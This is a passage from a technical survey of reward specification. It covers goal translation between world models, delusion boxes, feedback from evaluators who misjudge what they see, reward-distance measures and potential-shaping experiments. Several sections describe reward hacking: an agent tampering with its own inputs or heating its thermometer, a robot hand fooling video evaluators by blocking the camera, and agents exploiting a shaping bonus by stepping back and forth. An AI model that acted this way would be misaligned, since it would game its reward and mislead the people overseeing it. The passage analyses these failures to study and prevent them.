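The middle of the corridor is harder to translate. Old place 3 was both third from the left and second from the right, but in the new corridor those are two different places. The map gives the place second from the right about twice as much weight as the place third from the left. The method returns this answer even though nothing in the corridor shows which description the designer had in mind.

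The simulation is also poor there. A step right from new place 3 always leads to place 4, but translating to the old model, stepping right and translating back gives place 4 a probability of only 0.36 and place 5 a probability of 0.50. The utility for the right end carries over because it does not depend on the places that the map confuses.

This is thin evidence for the method. The designer never gave the five places any values, so the only check on the result is whether it seems sensible. The program found several local optima, and nothing guarantees that the best of ten runs is the best possible. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large ontologies. Unlike the theorems about EPIC and STARC, the paper does not bound how much utility an agent could lose by following the translated goal.

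### States that structure cannot tell apart

A goal is harder to translate when it depends on something the agent cannot see. Suppose a sealed box contains a coin. The agent can leave the box alone or turn it over, which swaps heads and tails, but its sensors always show a closed box. The utility is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A new model has the same two states, labeled X and Y.

The total divergence is zero whether φ translates X as heads and Y as tails or the reverse, because in either case turning the box over exchanges the two states and the sensor reading never changes. The two maps give opposite utilities, so with the wrong one the agent turns the coin over exactly when it should leave it alone.

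If swapping two states leaves every transition and sensor probability the same, then swapping them in φ and φ⁻¹ leaves the total the same, so a better search would not distinguish them. Any method that uses only the structure of the models must either choose between the states arbitrarily or give them equal utility. To do better, it needs other information, such as a record that the coin was heads up when the box was sealed, together with knowledge of which new state corresponds to heads.

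*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a related problem for learning. Two states produce the same observation, but one is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. Each of two actions leads to a different one of these states. The agent does not know which action leads to which state, and it cannot find out from experience.

The proposed remedy is to reward only differences that some experiment could reveal. A state is then defined by the probability of each possible observation after any sequence of actions. Any predictive model supplies these probabilities, so the reward is defined in every ontology and needs no translation. For example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight but does not know which metal is heavier. Its reward depends on what would happen if it weighed a ball, so the goal is the same whatever the model calls the two metals.

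Kosoy proves that the agent can estimate any such reward if the reward is continuous and a chance mixture of states is worth the average of their rewards. For each one, there is an experiment that ends with probability 1 and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward of its starting state. However, nobody can use such a reward to express a preference about a coin in a box that can never be opened. The restriction to these rewards also seems to exclude goals that may require the agent's own destruction, such as those of a bodyguard robot that should sacrifice itself to save someone.

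### Goals over percepts and goals over a learned model

A simpler way to avoid translation is to define the goal over percepts, the readings the agent receives. These stay the same when the agent changes its model. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising the numbers it receives through a reward channel.

An agent rewarded for its sensor readings can improve them without improving the world. A heating controller rewarded for a thermometer reading of 20 °C could warm the thermometer instead of the room. Ring and Orseau (2011) model this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with a "delusion box" that lets the agent change its own inputs.

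Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates their argument. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that such a box exists. Using the box is worth at least p, because a working box gives a constant reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most rp + (1 − p), where r is the average reward available without the box. If r is 0.8, using the box is better once p exceeds 1/(2 − 0.8), or about 0.83, and exploring can bring p close to 1. Hibbard notes that the argument is not a complete proof.

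The alternative in the same paper is a model-based utility function, which the agent computes from the states of a model it has learned from its actions and observations. In one example, a variable in the environment keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent can see the variable, but it can also overwrite its own view. It earns 1 whenever its guess on one step matches the variable on the next. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its view, it can only guess, for an average of 0.5, so it has a reason to keep its observations accurate.

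The designer has to write the utility function before the agent learns its model. Hibbard therefore proposes that the designer write a specification, such as a person's name, description and photographs, which a program matches to something in the learned model. When the model changes, the program can repeat the match.

This moves the translation problem into the matching step. The paper assumes that a suitable matching algorithm exists and acknowledges that a specification may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. For the sealed coin, "heads up" could match either X or Y. The argument against delusion also relies on two examples. It is weaker in a deterministic environment, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe what happens.

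A goal defined over percepts is vulnerable to tampering, while one defined over a learned model is vulnerable to more ordinary failures, caused by errors in the model or in matching the goal to it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives an example of a model error, in which someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

### Which concepts are certain to carry over

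In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a concept in one model must also be present in another. In their setup, Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of either hidden variable is known.

Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if X₁ and X₂ each determine her variable on their own. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent.

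The condition is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable must be a function of each. It is sufficient because both observations contain the value of Alice's variable, and any information they share has to pass through Bob's variable.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, so it can be determined from either one, and their detailed states are otherwise independent. Two good thermometers on opposite walls of a heated room nearly meet this condition, and the theorem allows for small errors. Suppose a new model predicts both readings equally well and its hidden variables explain why they agree. Room temperature is then almost a function of those variables, so a reward such as −|C − 20| can be rewritten in terms of them.

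A temperature goal therefore has better prospects than the quantum physics example suggests, but only if the two models still agree about some observations. The theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't give a way to find it. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent, and the theorem doesn't establish which of the things people value are natural latents.

### Feedback from people who misread what happened

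A program that learns a goal from people's feedback, rather than from a designer's specification, needs to know what those people thought they were judging. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes approved when the hand was only between the ball and the camera. If the program attributes that approval to the hand's actual position, it learns to reward putting the hand there. If it knows that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can attribute the approval to grasping.

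Lang and Forré describe each course of events by the strengths of features such as "the hand grasps the ball". The evaluator gives each feature a reward, and the return is the sum of each feature's strength times its reward. The feedback is based on the same rewards, multiplied instead by the strengths that the evaluator believes are present. A human belief model specifies the features, their true and believed strengths, and any known restrictions on the rewards. Given this model, a program can search for feature rewards that explain the feedback and then apply them to the true strengths.

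Several sets of feature rewards may explain the feedback equally well. The ambiguity is the set of differences between the returns they produce. It is a form of partial identifiability that here comes from the evaluator's beliefs. Each difference comes from a change to the feature rewards that doesn't affect the feedback. If no such change affects the return, the belief model is complete.

In one example, an evaluator judges computer code by four features: vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block of code is valid but contains a vulnerability, so its true feature strengths are (1, 0, 0, 1). The evaluator misses the vulnerability and believes they are (0, 0, 0, 1). If the evaluator notices no vulnerability in any other block either, the feedback contains no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a return function that rewards them fits the data perfectly.

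Suppose we add a block whose vulnerability the evaluator does notice, so the evaluator believes its strengths are (1, 0, 0, 1). If the feedback is 2 for the misread block and −3 for the new one, then validity is worth 2 and a vulnerability −5. The program can infer that the misread block is really worth −3 although the evaluator gave it 2, so the evaluator does not need to be right every time.

Completeness holds if, for every possible course of events, the true feature strengths are a weighted sum of strengths that the evaluator believed on some occasions. This condition is also necessary if any combination of feature rewards is possible. In particular, if a harmful feature can occur and its reward is otherwise unrestricted, the evaluator has to notice it at least sometimes.

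### A linear translation between feature sets

Nobody has a full list of the features a human evaluator uses, so a designer must use a substitute model. Lang and Forré define the substitute as covering the evaluator's model if it can reproduce every combination of true return and feedback that the evaluator's model allows. They prove that if the substitute covers the evaluator's model and is complete, any rewards in the substitute that explain the feedback give the correct return.

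By the next theorem, a substitute that allows all rewards covers the evaluator's model if a matrix Ψ turns the substitute's features into the evaluator's, both for true strengths and for believed ones. If neither model restricts the rewards, the converse also holds. To see why Ψ gives coverage, let λ be the evaluator's features, λ̂ the substitute's and R the evaluator's feature rewards. If λ = Ψλ̂, then R · λ = R · Ψλ̂ = (ΨᵀR) · λ̂, so ΨᵀR gives the same return over the substitute's features. The same calculation with believed strengths shows that it also gives the same feedback.

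For a heating system, suppose the substitute's features are the hours spent at 18, 20 and 22 °C. An evaluator considers only "uncomfortable hours", the sum of the hours at 18 and 22 °C. A reward of −2 per uncomfortable hour translates to −2, 0 and −2 per hour at those three temperatures. If the substitute's only feature were the average temperature, no translation would exist, because a day at 20 °C has the same average as a day split evenly between 18 and 22 °C.

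The translation also has to preserve the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator overlooks the hours at 22 °C in a log, the substitute's version of the evaluator's beliefs must leave them out too. Ψ has to exist, but the designer does not need to know it.

A substitute can cover the evaluator's model and still be too ambiguous to use. Lang and Forré show this with a two-by-two grid containing a button and a movable hand. The evaluator wants the hand to press the button and cares only whether the hand is on the button, beside it or diagonally across from it, not how the scene is rotated or reflected. The evaluator sees the grid from below, so they cannot tell the upper row from the lower one.

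The designer's model distinguishes all 16 arrangements of hand and button. One possible reward gives 1 for pressing in one arrangement with the hand beside the button, and −1 for pressing in the same arrangement turned upside down. After any observation, the evaluator expects equal numbers of both kinds of press, so this reward adds nothing to the feedback. The feedback therefore cannot rule out the reward, even though the reward changes the true return.

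If the designer's model instead requires rotated and reflected arrangements to have the same reward, this possibility disappears. Because only pressing can be rewarded, three observations are then enough to determine the rewards for pressing in the three remaining kinds of arrangement. The restricted model still covers the evaluator's, but only because the evaluator is indifferent to orientation, which the feedback could not have confirmed.

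Lang and Forré prove theorems and analyse constructed examples, but run no experiments. They outline a practical version that would use the internal activations of a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, as the substitute's features. A linear function trained on the evaluator's feedback would turn these activations into rewards, and the program would then apply it to the network's activations for complete records of events.

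Some evidence suggests that such networks represent human concepts linearly. Reproducing the evaluator's mistaken beliefs in the same features is harder. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. However, a network can imitate a person's answers without its activations changing to match that person's beliefs. When the evaluator's only disadvantage is missing information, the same network can be run on only what the evaluator saw.

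The theory also assumes that evaluators give exact numerical scores. Comparisons reveal scores only up to an added constant, and with ordinary network activations that constant can distort the inferred return. The theory gives no bound for approximate translations, which are the most likely kind in practice. Lang and Forré propose starting with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs are known, so researchers can calculate the ambiguity in advance and compare it with what a program learns. A brief literature search found no later study that runs this test.

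## Controlled experiments with a known true reward

The theorems about EPIC, STARC and related distances assume exact calculations. In practice, researchers estimate these distances from sampled transitions, and one of the rewards is often a neural network with errors. To test the distances under these conditions, they run experiments in which they write the true reward themselves. They can then check whether the distance between equivalent rewards is near 0 and whether larger distances go with larger losses of return.

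### Exact distances in a small grid

In 2020 Gleave and colleagues compared hand-written rewards on a three-by-three grid, which is small enough to calculate EPIC exactly. One reward, Dense, is a rescaled and shaped version of another, Sparse, so the distance between them is 0 even though they look very different. Two other rewards, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy of walking along the middle row if every move goes where the agent intends. Their distance is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85 between their canonical forms.

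Path and Cliff lead to different behaviour once the floor is slippery. Under Cliff, an agent in the middle row risks slipping into a square with a penalty of 4, so the best policy is to walk along the top row and accept a penalty of 1. An engineer who only trained agents on the dry grid would see the same behaviour under both rewards and could wrongly conclude that the rewards were equivalent.

### Shaping that reappears in an estimate

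In PointMass, a larger test from the same paper, an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the origin. One reward function gives 1 when the agent is within 0.05 of the origin. A second adds potential shaping to the first, so the correct distance between them is 0. EPIC's estimate was below 0.001.

Gleave and colleagues also tried two simpler distances as baselines. The first, based on the correlation between episode returns, was 0.56 for the pair because the episodes start in different places. The second, the distance to the nearest equivalent reward, was 0.58 because the gradient descent used to estimate it did not get close enough to the matching version. In two harder tasks with simulated running robots, the second baseline often exceeded 1, its theoretical maximum.

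A rough version of EPIC also took only 17 seconds to make 25 comparisons in PointMass, with 95% confidence intervals at most 0.023 wide, whereas training three agents on each of the five rewards would have taken about four hours.

These rewards were formulas, so the program could compute the reward of any transition. A data set gives rewards only for the transitions it contains. Nyanhongo and colleagues (2025) show the effect of missing transitions in a world with eight states and one action, where the basic reward is 1 everywhere and is shaped by a random potential of up to 20. The canonical value of a given transition should be the same for every potential. Over 1,000 random potentials, the standard deviation of EPIC's estimate was 0 when the data contained all the transitions, 2.84 when a third were missing, and 7.36 when about 77% were missing. The last figure is several times the basic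 reward.

They then tested SRRD, their own distance measure, on a 20-by-20 grid and on a task in which a ball must reach a target while avoiding moving obstacles. In each trial they wrote a reward, shaped it with terms one to five times as large as the reward, and drew separate samples of transitions for the original and shaped versions. A randomly acting agent collected the samples over 1 to 2,000 runs. Because the two versions are equivalent, the correct distance between them was always 0.

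When one move in ten could end in a random state, the samples gradually covered more of the possible transitions. Averaged over 200 trials, SRRD's distance needed the least data to fall towards 0, followed by DARD's and then EPIC's. When the agent could only move to neighbouring cells, coverage stayed below 10% no matter how many runs it made. SRRD was still clearly the best, while EPIC did little better than correlating the raw rewards.

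This experiment contains only equivalent pairs, so a formula that always returned 0 would have scored best. The results show that SRRD removes shaping from sparse data, but a separate test is needed to show that it can still tell different rewards apart.

STARC's invariance can fail in the same way. Skalse and colleagues (2023) tested a STARC distance in Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. They measured the distance from the true reward to four others, where 0 means the same policy ordering and 2 means the opposite one.

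| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The true reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| A reward with a second, less valuable target | 1.26 |
| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The ranking is right, but the first distance, for the shaped copy, should be 0. Skalse and colleagues suggest that sampling noise raises it, because the estimate adds up absolute values, so errors can't cancel. Noise also explains why the last distance, for the negative, is 1.71 instead of 2. We can convert these distances into a similarity between the two normalised rewards, which runs from −1 to 1. The shaped copy has a similarity of 0.60 instead of 1, and the negative −0.46 instead of −1. Noise in both estimates pulls every similarity towards 0.

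Developers can therefore use the estimates to rank candidate rewards, but not to decide whether a candidate is good enough. A developer who accepted only rewards estimated to be within 0.5 of the true reward would have rejected one that was equivalent to it.

### Learned rewards in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested whether distance predicts how well an agent performs after training. They used PointMaze, where an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal, and compared four learned rewards. A regression model learned from the true reward of individual transitions, and a preference model learned from comparisons of short trajectories. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward on expert demonstrations together with an agent that tries to imitate the expert. One of these took only states as input, and the other took states and actions. A fifth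 reward, Mirage, was written by hand to make the distances misleading.

They estimated EPIC with three coverage distributions: transitions from an agent acting at random, from an expert, and from a mixture that switched randomly between the two. They then trained nine new agents on each reward and scored them with the true reward, both in the original maze and in a second one with the wall moved, where any policy from the first maze runs into the wall.

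| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
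| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The two learned rewards with small distances produced good agents in both mazes, and the two with large distances produced bad ones. EPIC ranked the four in the same order under all three distributions. It also followed regret closely when the researchers tested intermediate versions of the reward models during training.

The evidence is weaker for finer distinctions. With the mixture, the second adversarial reward is more than twice as far from the true reward as the first, but agents trained on it get only slightly lower return in the original maze. In the changed maze, agents trained on the preference model did better than agents trained on the true reward, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. If training always found the best policy, no agents could do better than those trained on the true reward, so this result reflects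 how the agents learned as well as which policies the rewards favour.

The comparison was also an uneven test of the learning methods, though that wasn't its purpose. The regression model trained on 10 million labelled steps and the preference model on 5 million, while the adversarial methods had 100,000 steps of demonstrations. Agents trained alongside the adversarial rewards performed well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained on the finished rewards failed.

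Gleave and colleagues also tried deliberately bad coverage distributions. One confined a random agent to a small square that did not contain the goal. The regression model's distance from the true reward rose from 0.036 to 0.705, and the preference model looked best at 0.463. Another used an agent that went to the wrong corner, which reversed the order of the two adversarial rewards. The ranking stayed the same under two distributions made mostly of impossible jumps, although in one of them the learned rewards' distances from the true reward all moved closer together.

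### The Mirage reward

Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one place, the "mirage", where it gives a higher reward than it does at the true goal. That place is far from the agent's starting point and behind the wall. An agent trained on Mirage therefore has a reason to go there instead of to the goal, and its return is among the worst in the table.

With transitions from the random agent, however, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards. The random agent seldom gets behind the wall, so the sample contains few transitions where Mirage and the true reward differ. The expert goes straight to the goal and provides even fewer, so the distance between the two rewards drops to 0.00005. With the mixture of expert and random moves, the distance rises to 0.397, because the expert moves take the agent round the wall and the random moves then take it away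 from the goal.

This does not contradict the paper's bound on regret, because poor coverage makes the bound's factor K large. Suppose an agent stays near the mirage almost all the time, but only one in 10,000 sampled transitions comes from there. K is about 10,000 in the version of the bound for finite environments. With PointMaze's discount of 0.99, an EPIC distance of 0.017 guarantees only that the regret is below about 270,000 times the norm of the true reward, which is too loose to be useful even though the distance is very small.

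The confidence intervals gave some warning. With random coverage, the interval for Mirage ran from 0.003 to 0.035, while the intervals for the learned rewards stayed within 1% of their means. An estimate that depends on a few rare transitions varies a lot from sample to sample. But if no sample ever reaches the mirage, those transitions can't widen the interval, so a narrow interval isn't evidence that the estimate holds outside the data.

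Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. They note that training an agent and watching it has the same limitation, since it tests the reward only in the places the agent visits. The mixture succeeded in an experiment where the researchers knew that a trap existed and had an expert, trained on the true reward, to lead the agent past the wall. A developer without that knowledge or such an expert can't be sure that a mixture of policies will reach the places where a reward is wrong.

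### What the dynamics add

EPIC creates another problem for learned rewards because it also evaluates them on impossible jumps that their training data never contained. Wulfe and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters, and whether DARD avoids it, in Reacher and Bouncing Balls. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls.

One reward equaled the shaped true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. Two others were regression models, one trained on ordinary transitions and the other on random combinations of states, of the kind EPIC uses. The table gives averages over five runs, with coverage from an agent acting at random.

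| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped true reward | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, ordinary transitions | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Regression, random combinations | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
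| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The two regression models are the most informative comparison. Their agents perform about equally well, but in Bouncing Balls the EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.690 for the first model and 0.014 for the second. The main difference is that only the second was trained on the kind of jumps that EPIC evaluates. In Reacher, the preference model's agents earn less than half as much reward as the ordinary regression model's. DARD ranks the two models in that order, but EPIC places the preference model closer to the true reward.

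DARD's advantage in Bouncing Balls is partly due to the design of the test. Wulfe and colleagues chose input features, including the squared distance between successive states, that would make the networks unreliable on impossible jumps. Reacher had no such hand-picked features, and EPIC's errors were smaller there.

The size of a DARD distance is also hard to interpret. The preference model does much more harm in Reacher, where its distance from the true reward is 0.064, than in Bouncing Balls, where its distance is 0.110. The regression model's distance in Reacher is 0.050, only slightly smaller than the preference model's, despite the large gap in return. As with STARC's estimates, the order of the distances is more informative than their values.

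Most of DARD's distances hardly changed when a learned neural network replaced the simulator that supplies its next states. The exception was Reacher with coverage from an expert, where the regression model's distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143 because small errors in the predicted states had a large effect on the rewards. The order of the distances stayed the same, but such errors can make two different rewards look alike.

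Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD is poorly suited to PointMaze, the environment from the EPIC experiments. When time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly, all the transitions that DARD compares have almost the same reward, so noise in the reward model can be larger than the differences between them. Knowing the dynamics therefore helps most when nearby transitions have clearly different rewards.

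### Regret in thousands of random comparisons

The maze and robot experiments compare only five or six rewards at a time. Skalse and colleagues ran a much larger test in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards using 223 distances, each a different combination of canonical form, normalisation and final measure. They then calculated how well each distance correlated with regret.

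Regret is the share of the possible range of return that an agent loses under one reward by following the best policy for the other. The researchers calculated it in both directions and took the average. In the table, L1 is the sum of the absolute values and L∞ is the largest of them. A weighted norm weights each transition by its probability, so impossible transitions don't count.

| Canonical form | Normalisation and final measure | Proved sound and complete? | Correlation with regret |
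|---|---|---|---|
| None | L2, L2 | No | 0.618 |
| EPIC | L2, L2 | No | 0.778 |
| DARD | L2, L2 | No | 0.782 |
| DARD | L1, weighted L1 | No | 0.861 |
| Value-adjusted levelling | L∞, L∞ | Yes | 0.756 |
| Value-adjusted levelling | L2, L2 | Yes | 0.856 |
| Value-adjusted levelling | L1, L1 | Yes | 0.873 |
| The same without averaging over next states | L1, weighted L1 | No | 0.876 |
| The same without averaging over next states | L1, L2 | No | 0.240 |

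With the same norms, value-adjusted levelling beat EPIC's canonical form in 40 of 42 cases. It was also used in eight of the ten best distances. These results support the argument for removing successor redistribution as well as shaping.

The distance with the highest correlation removes shaping but not redistribution, so it lacks the full guarantee. Skalse and colleagues suggest that its weighted norm may have an effect similar to removing redistribution, since it ignores impossible transitions and nearly ignores rare ones. With an unweighted L2 measure, the same canonical form's correlation drops to 0.240. EPIC's canonical form is just as sensitive to the choice of norms, and one choice lowers its correlation to 0.052.

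Conversely, a sound and complete distance that uses L∞ has a correlation of only 0.756, below that of ordinary EPIC. This is consistent with the theorems, because they bound the worst-case loss, while a correlation describes the typical pair. The experiment also considers only optimal policies. The proof matters more to a developer who wants protection against rare failures, and the correlation matters more for sorting many ordinary candidates.

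The researchers generated 192 environments and drew 16 pairs of random rewards in each, for a total of 3,072 pairs. They then moved from the first reward of each pair to the second in 16 equal steps, and compared the first reward with the reward at each step. They did this to include similar rewards, because two random rewards are almost always very different. The number of pairs compared overstates the amount of independent evidence, because many pairs share an environment and a first reward.

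This procedure may also have favoured EPIC. Each reward in these environments consists of 4,096 numbers, but after removing shaping and redistribution, only 96 degrees of freedom affect the ordering of policies. EPIC's canonical form keeps 4,064, most of which are therefore irrelevant to the ordering. Along a straight line between two rewards, the irrelevant parts change together with the relevant ones, so even a distance made up mostly of irrelevant parts rises as regret rises. The proof that EPIC is unsound instead uses two rewards that share a large irrelevant part and disagree about everything else. Random pairs joined by straight lines will rarely fit this case, but a reward model with a systematic error might.

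Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of their experiments because its value functions take a lot of computation, so nobody has settled how STARC compares with SRRD.

### Choosing skills and recognising agents

Two later studies tested reward distances in a different way, by using them for practical tasks. Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022), in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, used EPIC to choose among a robot's skills. Their robot first practises without any task and learns a range of behaviours, each with its own code. A separate network learns to score how well a movement fits a code, so every skill has a reward function. Given the reward for a new task, a program searches for the skill whose reward is closest to it by EPIC distance. The robot doesn't have to try anything out during this search.

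In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, the skill EPIC chose scored 95.9 before any further training. A random skill scored 16.7, and the best of ten random skills, picked by trying each one, scored 85.0. A systematic search that tried ten evenly spaced skills scored 97.3. In a task where the arm pushes a block, EPIC's choice scored 80.2, and the methods that used trials scored between 72 and 75. In a simulated kitchen, EPIC matched the best alternative at moving a kettle, but at a light switch it scored 182 to 187, against 208 for a search that used trials.

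These averages come from only three runs each, and the method requires a reward function for the new task that a program can query. Still, the results add to the evidence that EPIC can rank rewards usefully. Adeniji and colleagues sampled states uniformly from the robot's workspace, so many of the transitions were impossible jumps of the kind that misled EPIC in Bouncing Balls. Errors from these jumps may matter less here because the program only has to find a skill that is better than most.

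Nyanhongo and colleagues used distances between reward functions to recognise agents. They recorded the behaviour of several agents and obtained a reward function from each set of recordings, either inferring it with one of three learning methods or specifying it directly. A classifier then had to identify the agent behind an unlabelled reward from the closest labelled ones. A distance that always returned 0 would fail this test, although it would pass their experiment with equivalent pairs.

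The experiment covered seven settings, including computer games, robot manipulation and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 combinations. Its lead over EPIC was statistically significant in 22 of the 28, and its lead over DARD in 24. Average accuracy across all 28 was 67.3% for correlating the raw rewards, 69.9% for EPIC, 70.0% for DARD and 73.6% for SRRD.

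The gains were largest where the rewards contained the kind of shaping that SRRD removes. On the grid with hand-written, shaped rewards, SRRD reached 75.8%, while EPIC reached 69.3%, no better than using the raw rewards. With inferred rewards, SRRD's lead was usually smaller, and Nyanhongo and colleagues suggest that those rewards may also differ in ways other than potential shaping. SRRD also takes more computation than EPIC. With 1,000 samples in each of its two batches, SRRD needs on the order of a billion steps, as DARD does, while EPIC needs about a million.

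A reward distance can help a classifier recognise agents without predicting regret, because the classifier benefits from telling apart two agents that have different habits but earn the same return. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that regret shrinks to zero as the exact SRRD distance does, but neither of their experiments measures regret.

### The missing change of encoding

Nearly all these experiments compare rewards using a single state encoding. The second maze in PointMaze has a different wall, but it represents the agent's position and speed in the same coordinates. The random environments use a single numbering for their 32 states, and the grids use one pair of coordinates for each cell.

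Bouncing Balls is a partial exception. The learned networks receive features that a program computes from the scene, while the true reward depends on whether the agent is near its goal. The distance in effect pulls both rewards back to the same underlying transitions and compares them there. But Wulfe and colleagues did not compare different sets of features, so the experiment can't show how much of a distance comes from the encoding.

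The experiments therefore do not test the effect found in the calculation, where a second code for one state changed the EPIC distance. A direct test would store some grid cells under several codes, repeat the comparisons, and check whether the learned rewards rank differently when each code has equal weight than when each cell does.

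## Training experiments: when equivalent rewards teach differently

Potential shaping leaves a reward at EPIC distance 0 from the original, but that distance doesn't measure how quickly an agent learns from either version, or whether it learns at all. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested this with 160 training runs on two navigation tasks. Within each task, the settings they compared differed only in the reward and the size of the agent's view.

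### Hints from a map the agent cannot see

The agent has 324 steps to cross a nine-by-nine grid from one corner to the opposite one. In one task, a wall with a single opening blocks the way. In the other, a strip of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The map changes in every episode. Reaching the goal earns up to 1, and the reward is smaller the later the agent arrives. The agent has no memory and sees only a seven-by-seven or five-by-five patch of cells.

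One potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another is minus the length of the shortest route around walls and lava. Both are scaled to −1 at the start and equal 0 at the goal and in lava. A program computes them from the full map, so the reward includes information that the agent can't see. As a control, some agents instead got a bonus for every reduction in straight-line distance but no penalty for moving away.

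The shaping theorem assumes an agent that sees the full state. But Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the shaping terms cancel along every path regardless of what the agent sees, so the guarantee still holds here, apart from a small remainder when time runs out. The table gives the average success rate across ten runs after three million steps.

| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-route potential | One-way bonus |
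|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7×7 | 100% | 97% | 98% | 0% |
| Wall, 5×5 | 96% | 93% | 68% | not tested |
| Lava, 7×7 | 76% | 61% | 93% | 0% |
| Lava, 5×5 | 71% | 71% | 89% | not tested |

The shortest-route potential helped with lava because the unshaped agents' main problem was finding the opening. With the larger view, 88% of the unshaped agents' timed-out episodes ended on the near side of the lava. The straight-line potential made no clear difference there. The one-way bonus uses the same distances but ruined learning completely, because an agent can collect a discounted bonus of about 2 by stepping back and forth between two cells, while the discounted reward for reaching the goal is below 1.

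With the larger view, shaping also increased deaths during training. In the first 500,000 steps, 23% of episodes ended in lava without shaping, compared with 29% with the shortest-route potential and 53% with the straight-line potential. Lava has a potential of 0 and all other cells near it have negative potentials, so stepping into lava earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, that step earns about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. The discounted shaping reward over a whole episode is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so entering lava is never the best choice, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this. For a robot that trains on real hardware, these early deaths could matter more than the final policy, and measuring the distance between the rewards would not detect them.

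### Adding a constant to the potential

Suppose a designer adds a constant c to the potential everywhere except in terminal states, where it stays 0. An ordinary step then earns

γ(Φ(s') + c) − (Φ(s) + c) = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) − c(1 − γ),

which is c(1 − γ) less than before. A step into a terminal state earns c less, because no potential on arrival offsets the extra c on departure. After discounting, these losses add up to exactly c in every episode that reaches a terminal state, so such episodes keep their order.

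The individual rewards the agent learns from change a great deal. In this grid the shortest route is always 12 steps and γ is 0.99. Under the original shortest-route potential, an agent that stands still b steps from the goal earns 0.01 × b/12 per step. With c = 1 it loses 0.01 × (1 − b/12) instead, so waiting near the goal is now penalized. But the reward for reaching the goal nearly disappears. An agent that arrives on its twentieth step used to receive about 1.03 for that step, counting both the task reward and the shaping, and now receives about 0.03.

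Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried this shift because three of the ten agents trained with the shortest-route potential, the wall and the smaller view never learned, and went in loops until time ran out. In those runs, agents collected a total reward of 2.51 to 2.77 when an episode timed out, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal, so the small rewards for standing still looked like the cause. The shift turned those rewards into penalties, but two of ten agents still never learned, while all ten unshaped agents did.

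The cause is unknown. One candidate is the critic, the part of the learning program that predicts future return. With shaping, it has to predict the original return minus the potential, and a small view may not show enough of the map for the critic to work out the potential. The evidence for harm is limited, because the difference in learning between the shortest-route potential and no shaping was not statistically significant in this setting (p = 0.22).

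### Potentials taken from images

Most designers have no map from which to compute a potential. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) derive the potential using a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text. The model compares pairs of camera images and picks the one closer to a goal described in words. A second network learns from these choices to score each image. The potential is this score, squeezed into the range from 0 to 0.9.

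An error in such a score does less harm than the same error in a reward. If the model overrates an image, the agent gets too much reward when it reaches that image and loses the excess when it leaves. The excess cancels even if two images of the same situation get different scores.

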